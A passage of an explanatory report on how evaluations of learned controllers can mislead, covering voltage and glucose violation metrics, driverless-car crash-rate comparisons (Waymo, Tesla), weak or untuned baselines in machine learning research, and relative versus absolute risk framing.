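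Counting hours of violation can also hide changes in how far the voltage falls below the limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) tested whether the batteries of parked electric cars could support a network's voltage, and counted the hours in which the network's average voltage was more than 5% below nominal. Under light demand, there were 13 such hours without control and six with either reinforcement learning or droop control, a simple rule. The learned controller therefore reduced the count by 54% but did no better than droop control. Once the controllers had to respect the needs of the cars, the counts were 12 for reinforcement learning and 11 for droop control. Under heavy demand, every version had 17 such hours. Reinforcement learning raised the average voltage slightly, from 88.3% to 89.6% of nominal, but not by enough to change the count.

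The opposite problem arises when a headline gives only the total size of the violations. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) simulates future demand on a real German network where the controller could observe and adjust only 10% of the connection points. The controller reduced the total magnitude of violations by 98.9% compared with taking no action. Hoppe and colleagues also count the cases in which a violation remains, because the total does not show how many are left. Their data exclude situations with voltages more than 20% from nominal, on the grounds that protection equipment would deal with those.

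The choice of test days can make a controller look better than it is. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) compares a learned controller with an uncontrolled network over twelve months. Without control, the daily violation ratio sometimes exceeded 0.3, while the learned controller kept it near zero on most days. But the 28 days shown for each month came from the weeks in which the learned controller performed best. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about its bad weeks, which matter most to an operator.

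### Time below 70 and 54 mg/dL

An automated insulin system reads glucose from a sensor under the skin every few minutes and adjusts the dose from a pump. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness. The international consensus on glucose monitoring recommends that most adults with type 1 diabetes spend less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL (about 58 minutes a day) and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL (about 14 minutes a day). For older people and others at high risk, the limit for time below 70 mg/dL is 1%.

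The consensus also defines an event, which begins once glucose has stayed below the threshold for at least 15 minutes and ends once it has been back at 70 mg/dL or above for 15 minutes. Suppose one person has ten separate dips below 54 mg/dL in a week, lasting ten minutes each, and another has a single dip of 100 minutes. Both spend just under 1% of the week below the threshold, but the first person has no events and the second has one. An evaluation that reports only the percentage would show the same result for both.

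Human trials of insulin delivery systems provide a standard for learned controllers to meet. Most test commercial systems with control algorithms designed by engineers, not policies trained by reinforcement learning. In *Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Asian Patients*, participants spent an average of 1.7% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL after 12 weeks and 1.8% after 24, or about 25 minutes a day. Every participant met the 4% target for time below that level.

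*Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined trials of another commercial system, Control-IQ. The system reduced the time that glucose was below 70 mg/dL by 0.42 percentage points, or six minutes a day, with a 95% interval from less than half a minute to almost 12 minutes. The benefit was clear at night but not statistically significant during the day. A reduction of that size would bring someone who spends 4.3% of the time below 70 mg/dL within the target, but not someone who spends 5%.

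*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which hypoglycaemia was even rarer. In it, 26 adults on dialysis used a fully automated system for 20 days and their usual treatment for 20 days. Time below 70 mg/dL was 0.1% with the system and 0.2% without it. That is a reduction of 50%, or less than a minute and a half a day, but because the figures are rounded, the underlying reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. The larger benefit was less time with high glucose, which helped add about 3.6 hours a day in the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL.

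One participant had a severe episode of hypoglycaemia during the period with the automated system, while the algorithm was not running. Leaving the episode out is reasonable if the question is whether the algorithm chooses safe doses. It belongs in a report on the whole system, because a patient deciding whether to use the system also needs to know what happens when the algorithm stops. Leaving it out would not prove the algorithm safe, either. Even if the algorithm had run for all 520 patient-days without a severe episode, the rate could still be as high as about two a year per person, which is the approximate 95% upper limit from the rule of three.

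In *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a learned controller on simulated patients. The controller uses a neural network to predict how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin, and compares possible doses under disturbed conditions. A final safety layer keeps the chosen dose within programmed bounds. This guarantees a limit on the dose but not on glucose, which also depends on food, exercise and the patient's sensitivity to insulin.

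The researchers warn that group averages can conceal hypoglycaemia in vulnerable virtual patients. If 19 patients spend 1% of the time below 70 mg/dL and one spends 20%, the average is 1.95%, which meets the 4% target even though one patient is low for almost five hours a day. Checking each patient against the target reveals this. A simulation may still miss failures outside its model. For instance, if the simulated algorithm never stops running, the test cannot produce an episode like the one in the dialysis trial.

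### Choosing severity and duration limits before the test

The three fields settle in advance how to trade depth against duration, which robotics researchers often decide separately for each experiment.

| Measure | Depth | Duration | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin-hours | Each extra degree adds the same amount | Each extra hour adds the same amount | A zone of a building |
| EN 50160, low voltage | Limits at 10% and 15% below nominal | 5% of a week beyond the first limit, none beyond the second | A customer's connection |
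| Glucose targets | Limits at 70 and 54 mg/dL | 4% of the time below the first, 1% below the second | A person |

Kelvin-hours count every deviation but set no limit on the size of any one. An hour at 10 degrees too cold scores the same as 100 hours at a tenth of a degree too cold, although only the first might endanger a frail person or freeze a pipe. The measure also does not define an acceptable total, so a building owner has to set one.

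Two-level limits give a clear pass or fail and restrict deep violations more tightly than shallow ones, but they treat all violations between two levels the same. A supply voltage that is 11% low uses up the weekly allowance as fast as one that is 14% low. The glucose limits have no level below 54 mg/dL, so a minute at 50 counts the same as a minute at 30, although 30 is far more dangerous. Also reporting the lowest reading or the summed exceedance would distinguish these cases.

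Disagreements about the thresholds are partly about whom they should protect. A voltage harmless to a heater may stop a factory's electronic equipment, and ERGEG argued that limits reflecting the poorest networks in Europe no longer suited customers. A glucose target that suits a healthy young adult may be too loose for someone who lives alone and cannot feel low blood sugar coming on. The complaints at 18 °C suggest that even one person's comfort varies from day to day. Developers can allow for such differences by publishing results at more than one threshold, as Pan and colleagues did with the two voltage bands, and by reporting how many people or connections miss each threshold.

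## Crash records of driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide the largest public record of learned controllers in everyday use. Trained networks do much of the driving, and US operators must report crashes to the federal government. Waymo is the most established operator. Its crash rate measures the performance of the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations.

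Figures circulating in 2026 for driverless cars ranged from 95% fewer crashes than human drivers to more than twice as many. The underlying comparisons use different definitions of a crash and different baselines for human driving.

### Which crashes people and companies report

Drivers in California and Texas generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is injured or the damage exceeds $1,000. Arizona's threshold was $300 in the relevant years. Many drivers don't report crashes even above the threshold, partly to avoid higher insurance premiums, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

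Driverless car companies have to report far more of their crashes than human drivers do. California has required reports of any property damage from test cars since 2014. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order, which at first covered any physical contact. One company had to report a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold closer to the one for police reports. Comparisons of raw counts from before that date therefore include almost every scrape by a driverless car but only the human crashes that reached the police.

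### The Insurance Institute's study

To correct for this difference, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' written accounts of their crashes. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, which left 736 across all companies.

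For each incident, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. An airbag deployment always counted, but a tow did not, because a light knock to a sensor can immobilise a driverless car.

The researchers counted 80 incidents they judged reportable and 79 they judged possibly reportable, together 22% of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Waymo's cars drove 49.957 million miles in this mode, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its driverless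 cars still had one such crash every 780,000 miles. At the human rate, they would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance instead of 64.

The result depends heavily on the judgement about reporting, as the counts for driverless Waymos show.

| Incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
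| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found them in 68% of the incidents they had judged reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest, and concluded that their method probably overstates how many crashes were reported to the police. But the last group is by far the largest, with 577 incidents, so about 92 of them showed police involvement. Across all three groups, about 180 incidents did, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be 64%, so the main finding would hold.

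It also varies by city.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is weak evidence, because one fewer crash would have turned the 3% increase into a 48% reduction. Phoenix has the most miles for both Waymo and human drivers, but the city with the second most is San Francisco for Waymo and Los Angeles for human drivers. Weighting the human rate by Waymo's miles in each city and year changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 69%.

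Some of the figures for individual crash types are based on equally few events. Waymos ran into the back of another car 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure comes from two crashes. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Injury crashes are more informative. Waymos had 14, which is 81% fewer per mile than human drivers had, and another seven crashes of unknown severity.

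### From 95% fewer crashes to twice as many

In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, or "20x fewer". The figure covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June. Waymo's data page gives the difference as 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%.

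There are so few serious crashes that classifying even a couple differently would change the result. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and marks the crash as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 91% and the "20x" figure to less than 12x. Waymo does not publish deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result, although the total is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a test with no deaths.

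Milder crashes are more common. The figures on the same page work out to about 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed and 183 in which someone reported an injury, both 82% below the human baseline. Almost half of the 183 were rear-end collisions, which were only 48% below the human baseline, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below it.

A much worse pair of figures also circulated in July 2026: 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.1 for people. They match the results of Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, so they almost certainly describe test cars from more than a decade ago. Schoettle and Sivak compared only about 1.2 million miles of driving by Google, Delphi and Audi cars with all US driving in 2013, adjusted for unreported crashes. They note in their summary that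 the two confidence intervals overlapped and that the self-driving cars were not at fault in any of the crashes.

Three months later, a study that Google had commissioned from Virginia Tech reversed the ranking. Insurance Journal's *Crash Rates Lower for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports 3.2 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.2 for conventional ones, after adjustments for severity and unreported crashes. The two studies give nearly identical rates for human drivers, but their self-driving rates differ by a factor of almost three, probably because the second study left out minor bumps or counted them separately.

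| Comparison | What counts | Self-driving, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoettle and Sivak | Any crash the companies reported | 9.1 | 4.1 | +122% |
| Virginia Tech for Google | Crashes adjusted for severity | 3.2 | 4.2 | −24% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Possibly police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
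| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The two injury comparisons show almost the same percentage reduction, but the rates for both driverless cars and human drivers differ by a factor of more than two between them. Waymo counts every alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues generally left out crashes in which someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that correction, its reduction would be about 74%. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* suggests that robotaxis are probably even safer than the figures indicate, because some human crashes go unreported. This counts the correction twice for injury crashes, but it is a fair point for serious crashes and airbag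 deployments, because Waymo does not correct those human rates.

The choice of area matters most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's page gives 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from geography. The Institute's area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach more directly addresses what would happen if a person drove the same miles. It relies on the company's own model, but the data behind the weights are public. Correcting the Institute's human rate for unreported crashes, while keeping Waymo's own rate of 0.67, would give a reduction of 64% instead of 90%.

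Road type has a similar effect. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would usually lower the human rate and make a city taxi service look worse. Waymo and the Institute both exclude freeways. Their results also do not cover driving in snow, which is rare in the cities concerned. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped.

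Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would therefore look 74% worse if its rate of crashed vehicles were compared with the national rate of crashes. The Robot Report described the 2015 results as "nearly five times" the human crash rate, but Schoettle and Sivak's adjusted figures give a ratio of 2.2. Dividing the driverless cars' rate of 9.1 by 1.9 gives 4.8, so the larger ratio probably comes from an uncorrected count of police-reported crashes.

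### What the mix of crashes can show

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, so crash rates leave out companies such as Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had hit her. A crash count would record this as one crash. General Motors closed Cruise in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

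Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) with the mix involving human drivers, which can be done without the missing mileage. A language model sorted the companies' accounts into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. The data contain 2,450 incidents from every company that files reports, 828 of them from 2021 to 2024, the years that overlap with the human sample.

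Two differences held under every definition Jang tried. The share of crashes that involved a turn across oncoming traffic was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The Institute's data show a similar difference for single-vehicle crashes, which were 6% of Waymo's crashes and 13% of human drivers', a ratio of 0.47. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them.

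Driverless crashes also injure people less often, but much of that gap arises because many of the cars are empty. Someone was hurt in 28.1% of the 167 driverless crashes that Jang examined and in 65.6% of comparable human crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. The driverless car was empty in 87 of the 167 crashes, and someone was hurt in 13.8% of those, compared with 43.8% of crashes where it was occupied. Comparing only occupied cars with human drivers shrinks the gap to 21.8 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap. This figure is approximate because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

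None of these shares can be turned into a rate. Suppose a fleet has ten crashes per million miles, five of them with injuries. If it also had ten minor bumps over the same distance, the share with injuries would fall from 50% to 25%, even though the fleet would crash twice as often and injure just as many people.

The same problem affects a finding that TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) calls unexpected. In the Institute's data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. But per million total miles, day and night, Waymo had 0.52 crashes in the dark and human drivers had 1.09. Waymo's share is higher because its daytime crash rate was lower than human drivers' by an even larger percentage. The two can't be compared per mile of night driving because neither's mileage is available by lighting conditions.

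Jang's work also tests the Institute's method. The language model classified 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly so, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in proportion, the reduction would be about 61%. More worryingly, data on which part of each car made contact show that the driverless car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only seven of these from the companies' written accounts. Teoh and colleagues used the same kind of text to judge that Waymo was definitely or possibly the main contributor to only ten of its 64 driverless crashes. Waymo's own comparison counts every crash regardless of fault, because the company considers fault a legal question.

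The Institute's figures allow a rough correction for empty cars. Of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, 21 involved an injury or an unknown severity, which is 75% fewer per mile than for human drivers. The share of crashes in this group was 19% when the car was empty and 45% when it was occupied. If every car had been occupied and the share had been 45%, there would have been about 29 such crashes, and the reduction would be 66%. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes also fell by 82%. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the benefit.

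Empty trips may also add traffic. Whether Waymo's service causes a net increase in crashes depends on how many human-driven miles it replaces, so Waymo is wrong to argue that total driving would have to rise by more than 80%. If Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the human rate, injury crashes fall only if at least 18% of its miles replace miles that a person would have driven. An ordinary taxi service probably meets that condition easily, but a service that replaced no human driving would add crashes at any size.

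### The RAVE checklist and Tesla's robotaxis

In 2025, researchers from Waymo, the Insurance Institute and several other organisations published RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a list of good practice for such studies. According to Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, researchers following RAVE should match crash definitions and exposure on both sides of a comparison, and account for geography, road type and operating conditions. One of its main recommendations is to reconcile the different reporting rules.

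The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one system drives a million miles per crash against a baseline of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a baseline of 250,000. Both improve on their baselines by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

Waymo has published its own assessment of how its method meets the checklist. The two studies handle their data independently but share some assumptions about method, because two of the Institute's three authors also helped to write the checklist. Lin and colleagues note that operators generally have the best data on mileage and failures but also have an interest in the result. They recommend transparent methods and, where possible, independent replication. The Institute's study partly meets this recommendation, although it still relies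 on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

A comparison of Tesla's robotaxis with human drivers fails several of these tests. Rude Vulture's *Tesla’s Self-Driving Cars Crash Three Times More Often Than Human Drivers* counts nine crashes that Tesla reported to NHTSA between July and November 2025. Using a total of roughly 500,000 miles from the company's earnings report, it calculates one crash every 55,000 miles. For human drivers, it gives one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. By those figures, the robotaxis crash about nine times as often as human drivers, so the "three times" in the headline presumably uses a different human rate.

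One crash in 500,000 miles is two per million, close to the US rate when counting crashes and well below the rate of 3.3 when counting crashed vehicles. Tesla's 18 per million is five and a half times the 3.3 rate. But the nine reports include events that people might never have reported to the police. If only 22% of them were police-reportable, as in the Institute's sample, there would be two crashes, or four per million miles, with an interval from about 0.5 to 14. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because the stricter federal threshold already applied by then. The rates being compared also come from different roads and areas. The figures are a reason for concern, but they cannot establish a ratio of three, five or nine without the details of each crash and mileage by month and location.

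A person has to supervise a partially automated car and be ready to take over, so its crash rate reflects both the driver and the software. That rate is not directly comparable with the rate for a car with nobody at the wheel.

### Which human drivers to compare with

A baseline of the average human driver includes drunk, tired and distracted people. A Streetsblog (2026) headline calls this bar "way too low". The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, objects that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

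Waymo defends the average human driver as the right baseline for measuring how its cars affect current road safety. Researchers evaluated earlier technologies, such as automatic emergency braking, in the same way. Teoh and colleagues consider both the average driver and the attentive driver legitimate baselines, and stress that a crash rate below the human average does not make a service "safe". Waymo does not claim that it does, and says it uses a separate internal process before release to decide whether its cars are safe enough.

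A stricter baseline is the careful and competent driver, which British law uses for automated vehicles. Nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so there is no crash rate for such drivers to compare with Waymo's. By the Institute's figures, they would match Waymo if their rate of police-reported crashes were 68% below the average. If it were 50% below (an invented figure), Waymo's rate would be 37% below theirs.

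Waymo has tried to compensate for the missing mileage with simulation, using a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. In a separate study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The study included only crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so a careful driver might have avoided many of them too.

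Human taxi and ride-hail drivers would be a natural comparison for a driverless taxi service, since they cover similar streets at similar hours. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for these drivers across a wide range of outcomes. But researchers at the University of Michigan calculated a crash rate from ride-hail driving in 2023, and Teoh and colleagues say their own results are consistent with it.

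Human drivers of newer cars are a harder baseline to beat than human drivers overall. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average, but using them as the baseline lowered Waymo's reductions by only two percentage points each.

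## How common weak baselines are and how readers take percentages

Nobody can compare a driverless taxi with sober, attentive drivers, because the crash rate of such drivers is unknown. For the learned controllers in research papers, a strong baseline usually exists, but the people who hope to beat it are also the ones who choose it, install it and adjust its settings. To find out how often this inflates results, researchers can survey published papers and repeat the comparisons with better baselines.

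### Weak baselines in fluid mechanics

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) surveyed papers that use neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. Standard solvers, the programs engineers already have for this, run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer. A typical paper reports how much faster its network is than a standard solver.

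McGreivy and Hakim listed 258 researchers in the field and checked the titles of everything those researchers had published since 2016. They also checked every paper that cites either of two key articles. They found 358 candidate papers, 82 of which compared a network's speed with a standard solver's on a fluid problem. The search ended in April 2023, so the papers cover an earlier generation of networks.

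McGreivy and Hakim considered a comparison fair if the network and the solver had equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the solver was an efficient choice for the problem. Without the first rule, a solver on a coarse setting could appear orders of magnitude faster than the same solver on a fine one. Of the 76 papers that claimed a win for the network, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two possibly did, and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure, but the result still depends on their judgement of which solvers are efficient. The papers that passed tended to claim smaller gains.

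They then repeated the comparisons from ten papers, most of them highly cited, with stronger baselines. In seven of the ten, the standard solver beat the network. One network went from 24 times faster than its baseline to 10 times slower. Another went from 1,000 times faster to 7 times faster.

Only four of the 82 papers reported that the network did worse than the standard solver. Of the 76 that claimed it did better, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. To test whether researchers were leaving out unfavourable comparisons, McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of 60 papers about a type of network that is generally slower than standard solvers. Only seven compared its speed or computing requirements with a standard solver's anywhere in the text.

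The 79% isn't an estimate for safety results, because the survey excluded control problems and papers that compare networks only with other networks, as much of the research on safe reinforcement learning does. But the equal-accuracy rule has a close counterpart in control. Just as a solver can run faster by being less accurate, a robot arm can be made safer by slowing it down, since it usually hits things less hard. If a new controller has fewer force violations but takes twice as long, a fair test would also slow the baseline down. The incentives are similar too. McGreivy and Hakim blame the weak baselines partly on machine learning researchers' unfamiliarity with numerical methods, and partly on a culture that rewards new ideas and positive results.

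### Untuned baselines in control

The nearest equivalent in robotics is *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025), which looked at four drone papers. In each, a learned controller followed a path more accurately than a geometric controller, a classical design that calculates thrust and rotation from formulas. All four papers had optimized only the learned controller for a stated objective. Engineers usually adjust a classical controller by hand while the drone hovers, then keep the same settings for fast, curved flight. The four papers are not a random sample, so they don't show how common the problem is.

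Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the same objective, practice paths and information about the next ten points on the path. A search program chose the classical controller's eight settings. In 1,000 simulated flights, the learned controller's typical position error was 0.12 m and the classical one's was 0.16 m. With an arm attached to the drone, the errors were 0.12 m and 0.14 m respectively, but the classical controller scored slightly better on the overall objective.

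The learned controller still had a clear advantage when the drone had to react quickly. With 0.79 seconds to catch a thrown ball, the drone caught 65% of throws using the learned controller and 30% using the classical one, but with two seconds it caught nearly all of them using either. The learned controller did worse under unfamiliar physics. When the researchers optimized both controllers in a simplified simulation and tested them with realistic motors, its error was 0.86 m, compared with 0.23 m for the classical controller. These experiments measured accuracy, not safety violations, but a developer who compares violations has to adjust the classical controller in the same way.

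Comparisons between learned methods also need this care, and researchers disagree about what makes them fair. *EigenSafe* (2025) applies the same settings to every baseline, but the best settings for one method can make another perform very badly. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) instead starts each baseline from its published settings and describes any changes. One baseline, a Lagrangian version of the algorithm SAC, needed a learning rate 60 times lower on goal-reaching tasks than on running tasks. With the higher rate, its reward on one of the goal-reaching tasks fell to about zero. A developer who used one learning rate for every task could therefore have beaten this baseline easily.

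OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of the software library's documentation, warns that a poorly chosen starting value or rate of change for the penalty weight can lead to either low reward or violations. A baseline with this problem makes a new method look good on reward if the baseline is too cautious, or on violation rate if it is not cautious enough.

Even the choice of cost limit can determine which baseline is stronger. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) carried out 2,480 training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and compared the standard way of adjusting the penalty weight with the PID version. The table gives the average cost per episode near the end of training on the four navigation tasks, over ten runs each.

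| Task | Standard, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Standard, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.6 | 4.1 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 9.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button | 7.8 | 15.6 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Push | 8.9 | 10.7 | 25.4 | 20.4 |

With a limit of 10, the standard version stayed within the limit on all four tasks and the PID version on only one. With a limit of 25, the standard version stayed within it on one task and the PID version on three. A developer who tests only against the standard version and only at the customary limit of 25 may therefore choose the weaker baseline. On the other three tasks, the standard version exceeded that limit by less than the standard deviation between runs. Spoor and colleagues tried only one configuration of the PID version, so better tuning might change these results. They recommend testing at several limits.

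In *CRAX*, an older method overtook a newer one after retuning. One of PPO's settings restricts how far each update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O on a pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. All three overtook FOCOPS, which had won more tasks than either Lagrangian method in the main comparison. This was only one task, and P3O gained as well, so the result does not show that tuned Lagrangian methods would win overall. The costs of FOCOPS and the two Lagrangian methods stayed near the limit across most of the settings tested, so poor tuning in this benchmark distorted comparisons of reward much more than comparisons of safety.

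The ranking of the Lagrangian methods varies between benchmarks. In *HASARD* (2025), where agents learn from images, PPO-PID consistently met the cost limits and most often outperformed the other methods, including P3O. Plain PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limits but often had the lowest reward. But in *CRAX*, plain PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on more tasks than PPO-PID did. A paper that includes only one of these two methods may therefore have the weaker baseline for its tasks.

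Some apparent gains are due to chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 audit by Agarwal and colleagues of results on Atari video games. Several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed once the auditors accounted for the variation between training runs.

This evidence shows that weak baselines occur in research on learned controllers and can change which method performs best, but it does not show how often. No survey of safe control appears to give a figure comparable to the 79%, and no one seems to have measured how often papers on safe control omit the number of violations that remain. Some papers report this number thoroughly, including one by Yun and colleagues that also gives the exceedance summed over time.

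Drug advertisements can report a relative reduction in risk without the absolute reduction. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals* includes an Australian sample of 174 advertisements. Thirteen gave a relative reduction, none gave an absolute reduction, and two gave enough data for a reader to calculate it.

### How readers respond to each format

Medical researchers have run many experiments on how people react to these figures. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, combines 35 studies of health professionals and members of the public. A typical study described the same benefit in different ways. For example, if a drug lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%, participants might read that it cuts the risk by 50%, that it cuts the risk by five percentage points,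 or that doctors must treat 20 patients to prevent one fracture (the number needed to treat).

The table gives the average difference between formats in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. A positive number means that the first format scored higher.

| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative and absolute | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
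| Relative and number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute and number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

Relative reductions were clearly more persuasive than absolute ones, although people did not understand them better on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations means the average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about 75% of those who saw the absolute one. People understood the number needed to treat least well, which is a reason to be cautious about its equivalent for controllers, the number of episodes per violation avoided.

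The average effect on understanding is only 0.02, but the interval allows a moderate effect in either direction. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, concludes that relative figures reduce understanding. According to *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, an earlier review found that people judged a benefit more accurately when they saw the percentage affected with and without treatment. For a controller, the equivalent percentages are its violation rate and the baseline's.

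The way a benefit is expressed can also affect doctors' decisions. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking* describes an experiment in which general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug for ten years. When told that the drug would halve the risk of dying from cardiovascular disease, 90 of 132 doctors (68%) said they would take it, compared with 25 of 136 (18%) when told that it would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both descriptions fit a fall in risk from 2% to 1%.

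Unlike the first question, the second reveals the starting level and counts survivors instead of deaths, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the relative figure. Neither group of doctors was necessarily wrong, since people can reasonably disagree about whether one percentage point is worth ten years of pills. But the drug was equally good in both cases, so the wording should not have changed so many answers.

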